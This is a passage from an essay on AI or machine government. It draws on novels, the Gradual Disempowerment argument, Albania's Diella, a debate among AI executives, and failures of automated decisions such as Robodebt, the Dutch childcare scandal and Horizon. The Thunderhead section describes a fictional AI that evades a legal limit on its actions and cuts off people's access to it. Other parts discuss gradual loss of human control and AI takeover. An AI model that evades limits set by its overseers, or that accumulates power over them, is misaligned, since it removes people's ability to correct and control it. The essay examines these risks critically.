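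The public has only exchanged a bad secret computer for a better one, though most viewers will be relieved. Finch built restraint into his Machine, but nobody outside a small group of friends can check that it is still there.

### Prime ministers made of software

In Ray Nayler's novel *Where the Axe Is Buried* (2025), voters in Western Europe have knowingly given up human government for AI Prime Ministers, which are supposed to be more efficient, objective and peaceful than politicians. The AI does the work of a head of government, while parliaments and their staff remain in place. The Federation, to the east, is a police state whose President has stayed in power by repeatedly moving his mind into new bodies.

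Given that neighbour, it is easy to understand why voters chose a prime minister with no body to preserve and no fortune to hide, which looks like the exact opposite of the President. But the two systems share a weakness, because both have stopped practising how to replace a ruler.

One of these artificial minds malfunctions in a republic on the edge of the West. Nurlan, a minor parliamentary staffer, tries to save his country and makes matters much worse. The crisis threatens to spread and bring down both the Western order and the Federation.

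It matters that the person who has to act is a staffer rather than an opposition leader. When an elected government fails, an opposition has usually spent years preparing to take over, with a leader, a programme and people who know how a ministry works. Nobody maintains an opposition to a machine prime minister that is meant to be objective, because opposing it looks like opposing arithmetic. Voters may therefore keep the legal right to dismiss the machine but have no government to replace it.

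To avoid becoming dependent on an AI Prime Minister, a country might appoint one for five years at a time and require human ministers to govern every sixth year. The country would lose some efficiency in the human years, but voters would learn whether they could still choose to be governed without the AI.

### The Thunderhead and the one thing it may not do

Neal Shusterman's *Thunderhead* (2018), the sequel to *Scythe*, has the best ruler in this group. The Thunderhead grew out of the cloud, the computer network that stored everyone's data, and replaced governments as it proved better at governing. It has ended poverty, crime and nearly all accidental death. It talks to anyone at any hour, and most people love it.

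Death is the one area the Thunderhead doesn't govern. Since nobody dies naturally, people called scythes kill a certain number each year to limit the population, and the law forbids the Thunderhead to interfere with them or even speak to them. The founders thought only human beings should decide who dies.

This limit is sensible, but its result is terrible because the scythes are the one corrupt institution left. Scythe Goddard enjoys killing and gathers followers who feel the same. The Thunderhead sees all of it but is not allowed to intervene. Shusterman compares human and machine rule more fairly than most writers of such stories, and in his version the machine governs better.

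But the Thunderhead can get around this limit without breaking the letter of the law. When it foresees an attack on two decent scythes, it arranges for Greyson Tolliver, a young man training for its own agency, to be in a position to save them. A ruler that knows everyone's habits can get around almost any rule about what it may say or do directly. Such evasion is easiest to excuse when the reader welcomes the result, as here.

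At the end of the book, after the scythes' leaders drown through Goddard's treachery, the Thunderhead classes everybody except Greyson as "unsavory", a status that bars people from talking to it. It goes on running the world, but people can no longer bring it requests or complaints as they always had, and they learn at once that this was a privilege it could withdraw.

| Work | Who installed the machine | Can people appeal? | Can they replace it? | What removal costs |
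|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Franchise" | The country, by trusting ever smaller samples | No | Yes, but hardly anyone wants to | Little: print ballots again |
| *The Tale of the Big Computer* | Nobody in particular, one task at a time | Only to other parts of the system | No, people can't do the work | Mass death, as the breakdown shows |
| *Person of Interest* (Samaritan) | Officials, whom Greer deceived | No, the public doesn't know it exists | Not by any lawful means | A virus that damages computers worldwide |
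| *Where the Axe Is Buried* | Voters tired of politicians | Parliaments survive, with the machine governing | In principle, but no other government is ready | Possibly the whole Western order |
| *Thunderhead* | People who found it better than governments | Yes, until it stops listening | Nobody has a way to do it | Unknown, since it runs everything |

The voters in Nayler's novel gave the clearest consent, but that did little to help them when the machine failed. The voters in "Franchise" have the best chance of getting out, because they handed over only one job and remember how to do it. Colossus, with its sealed controls, is an extreme case, but people can also become unable to remove a machine whose controls they can still reach. Even in the Culture, where people may leave, those who join another civilisation give up the technology they grew up with.

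### Gradual disempowerment

Alfvén's route has a counterpart in recent research. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power or even wanting it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, buying and complaining.
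2. They also serve people because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.
3. AI that does this work more cheaply removes the need. Competition punishes any firm or state that holds back.
4. Voting and buying then weaken as well, since people who earn little have less to spend and less to threaten anyone with.
5. Losses in one area speed up losses in another. Firms that no longer depend on workers can use their money to change the laws that protected workers.

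The second step matters most, and some oil-dependent states show how it might work. A government that gets its money from oil rather than taxes on wages can ignore its citizens, and several do. If AI companies came to pay most of a country's taxes, its government might treat the companies as its constituents.

Norway is a good counterexample. It has a great deal of oil and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world, probably because its democracy was already strong when it found the oil. That suggests the outcome depends on institutions as well as on who pays the taxes. This is less reassuring for countries with weak institutions, and no country has yet replaced every kind of human labour with machines.

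Critics also point out that people would have AI on their own side. If each person's assistant served that person, it would warn of the danger and help people organise against it. But a warning doesn't always change people's incentives. Fishing captains may all know that the cod are running out, yet each still gains by going out tomorrow. AI could improve matters by helping the captains negotiate and police a quota, provided the people who profit from the present arrangement don't have better negotiators.

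Another objection is that people can be rich and safe without being needed. Pensioners produce little, and governments take good care of them. But pensioners also vote in large numbers, and their children work and vote. The comparison supports the objection only if votes still influence governments when nobody's work is needed, which is the point in dispute.

Some people who worry about AI expect a faster and harsher disaster, in which a single company or general uses AI to take over, or an AI takes over for itself. Wiener would have recognised the first of these dangers. But the slow and fast disasters could both happen, and a country that had already replaced its soldiers and officials with machines would be much easier to seize.

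The argument is hard to test. Most people already can't run a power station or check a bank's accounts, and they are better off leaving these jobs to others. A theory of slow disempowerment therefore needs a way to tell which transfers of control are harmless. Reversibility is probably the best guide. A city that lets software time its traffic lights can quickly go back to fixed timers, but it couldn't quickly take back control of its water supply after dismissing everyone who understood it.

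### What people tell pollsters

Surveys suggest that many people would accept a machine in government, at least when the question is hypothetical. In 2021 the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about giving some national parliamentarians' seats to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour.

Support varied widely between countries. It was 66% in Spain, 59% in Italy and 56% in Estonia, while 69% of people in Britain were opposed. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents approved, while 60% of Americans did not. If the researchers split the sample evenly, they surveyed about 250 people in each country, and each figure could be off by around six points. That margin is too small to explain the gap between Britain and Spain, but Estonians may have been evenly divided.

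The question also combines two ideas, having fewer politicians and giving their seats to an AI. Many people would like fewer politicians whatever happened to the seats, so a yes from them is little evidence of support for AI. The question doesn't describe machine rule either, since an AI with some seats in a parliament can lose a vote. In 2019 the same centre asked Europeans a closer question, about letting an AI make important decisions on the running of their country, and about a quarter were in favour. The questions were too different for the two results to show that support doubled in two years.

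Both surveys came before ChatGPT, so most respondents were judging something they had never used. The most important question here is whether people would still agree if they couldn't reverse the decision later, and neither survey included it.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, an AI system whose name means "sun", would join the cabinet and take charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, 2025). Diella already existed as a chatbot, with an avatar in traditional Albanian dress that had the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha.

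Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, defends his AI minister, Diella, with the familiar argument for machine rule. He told *The New York Times* that Albania is a country of cousins, and that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea quotes the remark in *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), its report on a lawsuit by Anila Bisha, the actress who plays Diella. Bisha had agreed to play an assistant on a government website, not a minister, and is asking for €1 million. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case go ahead.

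Politicians have tried AI avatars before, mostly as candidates or advisers. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* argues that Diella is different because procurement is real administration and the software would probably help decide which bids win. The government had not published details of how it would work.

A year later it was still hard to say what Diella did. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) found that its role in tenders was unclear. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated announcement from the government's Media and Information Agency, reports that the economy minister described AI in procurement as a goal for the autumn of the following year.

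Meanwhile, prosecutors had begun to investigate the state agency that built Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The suspect contracts don't include Diella's own development. Even so, the affair shows the gap in Rama's argument, because although the software has no cousins, the people who write it and feed it data do.

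Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for a virtual minister, Diella. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court found that the decrees had never made Diella a member of the cabinet, and that Diella is a data-processing platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently.

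Rama won the case because the court found that the system called the world's first AI minister is not a minister. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions, as *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports.

The court's general remarks on AI matter more than the result. It said that a technological system can't create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the law gives to officials. Officials stay responsible for whatever they do with AI and may not use it as an excuse. Institutions must also be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with it. The High Programmers and Wei could not have ruled as they did under these rules.

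By then Rama had changed his tone. He told the United Nations in September 2026 that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every public decision must have behind it a human institution and a named person whom people can hold to account, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). In November he announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement with Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that losing bidders will be able to check the process by hand, page by page.

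This arrangement is much better than the one Rama first advertised. It is also well short of machine rule, since Diella is at most an administrator and Albania could remove it tomorrow without much trouble. That could change if the state comes to rely on the two systems and lets go of the officials who know how to judge a bid, because it would then have no one able to use its right to check tenders by hand.

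### The argument among AI companies

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand power to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that curing cancer in exchange for all "agency and control" would be a terrible sales pitch. Later, on 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Both quotations come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*.

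Three days after Wang's post, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, presented these remarks as resistance to a view inside Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Some Anthropic employees reportedly think humanity may eventually need to leave certain decisions to superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than any person. A company spokesperson responded that chief executive Dario Amodei has repeatedly argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

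Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* has a longer extract that includes his reasoning. For thousands of years, defenders of autocracy have said that it decides faster and better than democracy. Amodei doubts they are right, but he would reject autocracy even if they were, because efficiency and security don't justify giving up self-determination. He thinks his argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI".

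This directly answers Asimov's Susan Calvin and anyone else who defends machines by their results. It works best against a machine that somebody imposes, and is harder to apply to Nayler's voters, who chose their AI Prime Ministers democratically. Amodei could reply, as Mill did, that self-determination doesn't include the right to give it up for good, but then it would be harder to condemn a vote for a machine that people could dismiss at the next election.

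His critics can point to some of his own remarks. The Straits Times cites a February interview with *The New York Times* in which he spoke of wanting to "turn it over" to AI where lives or safety are at stake. It also reports that in late 2024 he predicted AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order people around. He didn't address these remarks in his reply. The first could easily refer to tasks like driving a car. The second is harder to reconcile with his position, though predicting this doesn't mean he favors it.

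Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human agency while selling much the same automation as everyone else. His criticism is fair, and it applies to his own company too. All of these executives have a commercial interest in what they say, and Anthropic had gone public a week earlier.

His reply depends on a distinction between AI that governs people and AI that does particular jobs, such as designing a drug or writing software. Most people would accept the distinction, and it separates Diella from Landru well enough. But in Alfvén's history, and in the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, people hand over government by handing over such jobs. Anthropic has gone far in handing over one of them. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to its stock market filing. Engineers there can still overrule Claude, but going back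 to writing everything by hand would presumably slow them down a great deal.

Amodei accepts that some kinds of automation may need limits, above all AI that builds its own successors. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* describes his proposal to divide decisions about these limits among governments, companies, individuals and society at large, according to what is at stake. This avoids giving anyone too much power over AI, but a hospital, a bank and a tax office could each make a reasonable decision about its own work while nobody was responsible for noticing how much they had handed over to machines in total.

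## How governments' automated decisions have failed

Tax and benefit offices were letting computers make decisions long before Albania announced a virtual minister. These computers were at most administrators, not rulers like Landru or Colossus. But people lost their savings and sometimes their liberty because of the computers' output, and judges and public inquiries have since worked out what went wrong.

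### Danaher's threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher asked whether a government that relies on algorithms can still be legitimate. He wrote about systems already in use, such as tax authority software that picks people to audit, rather than computers that seize power. Officials in an algocracy may still make every final decision, but they work from information that algorithms have collected and sorted. In 1962, Ascher had made much the same observation about fictional computers.

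Danaher describes two worries. One is hiddenness, meaning that the systems collect and use people's data without their knowledge or consent. The other is opacity, meaning that people can't follow how the systems reach their results. He thinks opacity is at least as serious and gets less attention. His argument about it is short:

1. A public body may coerce people only through procedures that they can take part in and understand.
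2. The more a government relies on algorithms, the less people can do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the government's legitimacy, even if its decisions improve.

Danaher fears that public administration could become like an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free shelf space. This saves a lot of space, but no worker can find anything without the software. He doesn't think it is enough for taxpayers to know that tax software looks for likely cheats. He thinks they should also be able to question the factors it uses.

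He considers five remedies and doubts all of them:

- People could resist and dismantle the systems. But the systems are everywhere, and they do a lot of good, for example by catching tax evasion.
- The law could require a human being to review each decision. But the reviewer may not understand the system either, and if only experts understand it, the experts end up in charge.
- Drugs or implants could improve people's minds. But no modest improvement would let someone follow billions of data points.
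- Citizens could record officials, as officials record them. But a recording doesn't explain a calculation.
- Everyone could have a personal algorithm as an adviser. But someone else would have to build it, and in chess the best partners for a computer were people who deferred to it.

He accepts that some of these might work in combination. Another philosophy paper, *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity isn't wrong in itself and undermines a government only when it leads to violations of the public's rights. This argument fits the following cases fairly well. In two of them, the calculation was simple enough to explain, but the people it harmed had no good way to make anyone check it.

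### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployed people and students a benefit that depends on what they earn each fortnight, but its tax office mostly had records of only their annual income. In 2015 the Department of Human Services proposed comparing the two sets of records to recover overpayments going back to 2010. The Minister for Social Services put the scheme forward as a budget measure, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. When the records disagreed and the recipient didn't resolve the discrepancy, the department spread the year's income evenly over the fortnights and charged the recipient for any overpayment this implied.

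Suppose, in a simplified version of the rules, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. Two people each work 13 fortnights of the year at A$2,000 a fortnight, earning A$26,000. One claims the benefit only in the 13 fortnights without work, and the other claims it while working and hides the wages.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
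| Benefit received | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Benefit due | A$6,500 | A$0 |
| Real debt | A$0 | A$6,500 |
| Debt by averaging | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |

Averaging turns A$26,000 a year into A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, A$850 over the limit, the benefit would have been A$425 lower each fortnight, or A$5,525 over 13 fortnights. The honest person and the cheat get the same bill, and the cheat even saves A$975, because averaging ignores when they worked, which is the only difference between them.

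Income averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that it is therefore inaccurate for many people with irregular hours and for most students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, warned about averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

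Anyone who received a letter had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old. The department had the power to ask employers for the records, and its staff used to do so, but the scheme was meant to avoid that expense.

Government lawyers gave the first warning before the scheme began, advising that using averages like this would need a change in the law. The government went ahead without one. By the end of 2016 the scheme was facing heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how several oversight agencies also looked into the scheme and tribunal members repeatedly ruled against averaging. The department didn't appeal, so no higher tribunal made a ruling that would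 have been hard to ignore in other people's cases.

The Australian government stopped relying on income averages alone to calculate welfare debts in November 2019, when it was about to lose in the Federal Court. In four and a half years, its robodebt scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the Royal Commission, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese repeated in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. She recommended a body with the power to monitor automated decisions. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million, on top of refunds and an earlier settlement.

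### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands the computer did less of the damage and the rule did more. The tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance, and they have to cover part of the cost themselves. From 2013 it used a statistical model to choose which claims to check. Amnesty International described the process in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021):

1. The model learned from earlier claims that were known to be correct or incorrect.
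2. It gave new claims, and changes to old ones, a risk score.
3. Officials checked the claims with the highest scores, but they had no information about why a score was high.
4. Parents who couldn't produce all the paperwork could lose the benefit and have to pay back what they had already received.

The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related uses of nationality data. People on low incomes were also more likely to get a high score.

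A model like this can produce results that seem to confirm its predictions. Suppose that 10% of claims contain a mistake, whoever makes them, and that officials check half of the foreigners' claims and a tenth of the citizens'. They will find mistakes in 5% of all foreigners' claims and 1% of all citizens' claims. If the model then counts every unchecked claim as correct, it will rate foreigners as five times as risky as citizens.

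A high score ruined people because of an all-or-nothing rule. Without that rule, it would have led only to a tedious exchange of letters. A parent who received €10,000, owed a contribution of €1,000 and could prove paying only €900 of it might have to return the whole €10,000. The tax authority read the law this way, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, agreed for years. In October 2019 the court decided that the law had always allowed smaller repayments.

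The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was only partly about an algorithm, though journalists often describe it that way. In the case that first brought it to light, fraud investigators suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of its customers as a group. The model didn't choose those families, but they faced the same burden of proof as parents with a high score. They had to show that every document was in order, while the authority didn't have to show that anyone had cheated.

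Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in March 2017 that it had treated these families wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors set the advice aside. The National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion that August, but the rule stayed in force for more than two years after that. A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020. Mark Rutte's government resigned over it a month later, though he returned as prime minister after the next election. By 2025, when Palmen was the minister in charge of redress, the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, many of whom were still waiting for a final settlement.

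### Horizon

Horizon was a bookkeeping system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, and it didn't predict or assess anything. The British Post Office, a state-owned company, began installing it in 1999 in branches run by subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed shopkeepers. Subpostmasters had to make the cash in their branch match Horizon's figure.

An error in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, could change the amount of cash a branch was supposed to hold even when no cash had moved. In 2015, someone at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a transfer of £8,000. The screen seemed to freeze, so she pressed Enter again. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

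In earlier years, a shortfall could become a conviction like this:

1. The contract made subpostmasters liable for losses due to their own carelessness or error. The Post Office treated any unexplained shortfall as their debt.
2. They had to declare that the accounts balanced before they could go on trading. Some made up the difference from their savings. Others signed for cash they didn't have, which was false accounting.
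3. The Post Office investigated them and usually prosecuted them itself, although it was also the supposed victim.
4. It used Horizon's figures in court as proof that money was missing.
5. Many pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a trial for theft.

The fourth step was easier because of a change in the law. Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who used a computer's records as evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that its faults hadn't affected the records. Parliament repealed this rule on the Law Commission's advice. Since then, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If the defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that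 it was working correctly.

The Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of faults in Horizon. The barrister Paul Marshall says in Computer Weekly that defendants had to explain Horizon's problems to a jury when they could only point to the shortfalls. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked the court several times for more of Horizon's data but didn't get what she needed. She was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010.

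The presumption may still have mattered less than campaigners suggest. In *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a blog post on Post Office Scandal, a journalist writes that they know of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. The contract and the Post Office's silence about known bugs probably did at least as much harm. The old rule might not have saved Misra either, since a Fujitsu engineer would presumably have testified that Horizon was working.

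Trusting a computer because it is nearly always right is also a statistical mistake. Suppose that 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, and that once in every 10,000 balances Horizon reports a large shortfall that doesn't exist. Horizon would be right 99.99% of the time but still produce about 14 false shortfalls a year. If thefts of that size are equally rare, half of the people the Post Office accuses would be innocent.

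The Post Office and other authorities prosecuted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015. All but 50 to 60 were convicted, and 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, found a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves because of the scandal. He also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the Horizon system could be wrong. The Post Office still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, 2025).

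The Post Office had plenty of warnings. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed Second Sight, the forensic accountants examining the complaints, and it later spent more than £100 million fighting subpostmasters in court, as Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* recounts. It lost in 2019, twenty years after it introduced Horizon. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions, an unusual step.

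By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.731 billion in redress, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The inquiry had not published its final report by the end of November. Police were focusing on 15 suspects and preparing files for prosecutors, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*.

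The presumption is still in force. In March 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed to abolish it, then withdrew the proposal because they expected the government to change the rules of criminal procedure instead. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot saying that France, Germany and India all ask for more proof and that their courts still function. The government worries that almost any case may now involve a phone or a breathalyser. That is a reason to define the new rule carefully, and the Ministry of Justice has already suggested a sensible distinction between software that generates evidence, as Horizon did, and devices that only record it.

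### Which warnings came true

The three cases mostly support the warning that people and errors can be hidden behind the machine. In each, as in Walter Child's case in "Computers Don't Argue", a record or a rule was wrong, and the burden of proof fell on the person it harmed. *Paranoia* fits slightly less well, because its High Programmers tamper with the Computer on purpose, while few of the officials in these cases seem to have planned to harm anyone. The computer's answer helped them meet a target or defend their organisation.

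All three cases involved some coercion, but it came from debt collectors, tax officials and courts. No machine had aims of its own, hid anything from its makers, sought more power or resisted when people switched it off. Robodebt was an averaging calculation, and anyone with authority over it could have stopped it in an afternoon.

These cases suggest that an override does not solve the problem. Colossus's makers had no off switch. The Australian department, the Dutch tax authority and the Post Office all had one, but for years only people who didn't want to use it had access, so others who wanted to shut the systems down could not.

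The warning about helplessness has the least support. Robodebt took over checks from staff, who had stopped making them because of the budget and could presumably have started again. Comfort did not make the victims passive either, since subpostmasters campaigned for two decades.

The stories also tend to have the computer govern everyone, from street sweepers to the chief of police, whereas real governments used these systems on people who had little money and no lawyer. Robodebt would probably have ended within a month if it had sent its 400,000 false bills to judges, journalists and senior civil servants.

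Danaher's worry about opacity applies only to the Dutch model, whose scores even the officials who used them found puzzling. Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough for a schoolchild to check. Its victims needed a right to see the calculation and someone obliged to listen when they found the mistake, which would cost much less than any brain implant.

### When automated decisions do better

These failures don't show that officials would have decided better by themselves. People are often inconsistent and prejudiced, and Danaher accepts that statistical rules have predicted better than human experts in some fields. He says the rules can also be fairer if their makers take care to keep old prejudices out of them.

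Some of the best evidence on automated decisions comes from American bail hearings, where a judge has to predict whether a defendant will come back for trial. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) trained an algorithm on New York City cases and estimated that it could reduce failures to return by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more failures, while also narrowing racial gaps. These estimates come from simulations that depend on guesses about what jailed defendants would have done if released.

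In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overruled its recommendations. The other 10% did better, so a ban on overruling the algorithm would have made their decisions worse.

*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favorable result from an actual experiment, in which a Wisconsin judge saw a risk score in randomly chosen cases. The score didn't noticeably improve the judge's decisions, and following it automatically would have made them worse. The risk score was a simpler tool than the New York algorithm, which may explain part of the difference.

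The most encouraging trial was in child protection. Grimon and Mills, in *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection*, gave some teams of social workers a risk score for each reported child and withheld it from others. Where teams had the score, roughly 30% fewer children went to hospital with injuries, and racial gaps in investigations shrank. Surprisingly, these teams did not simply follow the score. They investigated more of the children it rated as low risk, apparently because having the score let them concentrate on details it missed. The trial is good evidence for using algorithms to advise social workers, but it did not test letting them make the decisions.

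A system can also predict well and still be unfair because of the goal it is given. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the United States tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it didn't know anyone's race. Much of the gap came from audits of people who claimed a tax credit for low earners. When they simulated a system that looked for the largest amounts of unpaid tax, Black claimants of that credit no longer faced more audits than other claimants. The gap grew when the system looked for wrongly claimed credits, which are easier to prove and usually smaller.

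Automated systems can also fail despite good intentions and careful testing. After the benefits scandal, the city of Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for spotting doubtful welfare applications. It consulted experts and welfare recipients, and corrected the bias it found against foreigners. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in 2025 that in a live trial the model was biased against Dutch citizens and women instead, and was hardly better than the city's caseworkers. The city dropped the model before it could do much harm.

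Amsterdam could do that because it compared the model with its own staff on real applications and had decided beforehand to stop if the results were poor. The bail and child protection studies were similarly possible because a missed court date or an injured child shows fairly soon whether a decision was wrong. Robodebt also began with a pilot. If the department had checked a few hundred of the averaged debts against people's payslips and acted on the result, the scheme would have ended with the pilot.

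## What fiction can and cannot tell us about real machines

Nobody can test Colossus the way a welfare office can test a model, by trying it on a few hundred real cases before relying on it. Colossus kills people to get its way because D. F. Jones wrote it like that, and another novelist could have written a machine that accepted the President's refusal and went back to watching for attacks. So people can agree about what happens in these stories and still disagree about whether they are evidence of anything.

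### The objection from fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in an essay of 16 October 2007 that stories are not evidence about real machines. When he brought up the subject of AI, people usually answered by mentioning the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*, summarized the mistake for new readers as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements "invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction".

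Yudkowsky's case rests partly on probability. A forecaster can give the stock market a 60% chance of rising and a 40% chance of falling, but a novelist has to pick one. Each further choice makes the plot more vivid but less likely to happen. "The Return of the Archons" shares an eight-step plot with many other stories. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, which is a generous assumption, the whole sequence would have a probability of 0.7⁸, or about 6%.

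Yudkowsky thought people treat a film more like the history of a foreign country than like a prophecy. Nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, but he thought someone who hears of a plan to build a very capable AI would ask whether that didn't lead to war last time. He once caught himself doing much the same. When someone cited a character by the novelist Vernor Vinge as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then remembered that the character was fictional.

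He worried most that borrowed stories stop people from imagining anything for themselves. A journalist who asks whether the future will be like *2001* or like the film *A.I.*, for example, leaves out every future that no film has shown.

The objection applies equally to optimistic stories. The good behaviour of the Minds in Banks's novels is no reason to expect the same of a real superintelligence, and Asimov's Machines are no reason to trust a real computer to run the steel industry.

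### Why most of the machines in print fail

Fiction may contain so many failed machines only because stories about failure sell, though even a reader who distrusts any single story may feel that the pattern must mean something.

Suppose writers produce 1,000 stories about machines that govern well and 1,000 about machines that govern badly. Publishers accept 1% of the first group and 10% of the second, because disasters make better plots. They then publish 10 stories about good machines and 100 about bad ones, so about 91% of the published stories show machines governing badly, even though writers produced equal numbers of each.

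More generally, let *p* be the share of imagined machines that are bad, and let a bad machine be *r* times as likely as a good one to reach print. The share of bad machines in print is then:

*rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

If bad machines were ten times as likely as good ones to reach print, 53% of the machines in print would be bad even if writers had imagined nine good machines for every bad one.

The tenfold figure is invented, but publishers and studios probably do favour stories about bad machines. The Royal Society's 2018 report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* points out that storytelling favours conflict and that a world in which nothing goes wrong is dull to read about. Film studios add to the effect by approving new films that resemble past successes. Banks avoided the dullness of a perfect world by setting most of his novels at the edges of the Culture, among spies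 and wars.

The preference isn't the same everywhere. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) reports that Western stories mostly show very aggressive machines, while Japanese ones more often show a friend or a tool, such as the robot cat Doraemon. Ascher's survey suggests that the preference was absent from a trade magazine for people who worked with computers.

Someone who knew *r* exactly could correct for it, but would then know only what writers had imagined. Even if half of those writers expected machines to govern badly, they might all be wrong.

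News coverage of real systems is similarly skewed toward failure, since newspapers report Robodebt and ignore a benefit office that pays everyone the right amount. Researchers can visit that office and count its mistakes, but they can't count the fictional machines that would have governed well, because there is no fact about how those machines would have behaved.

### What a story can show anyway

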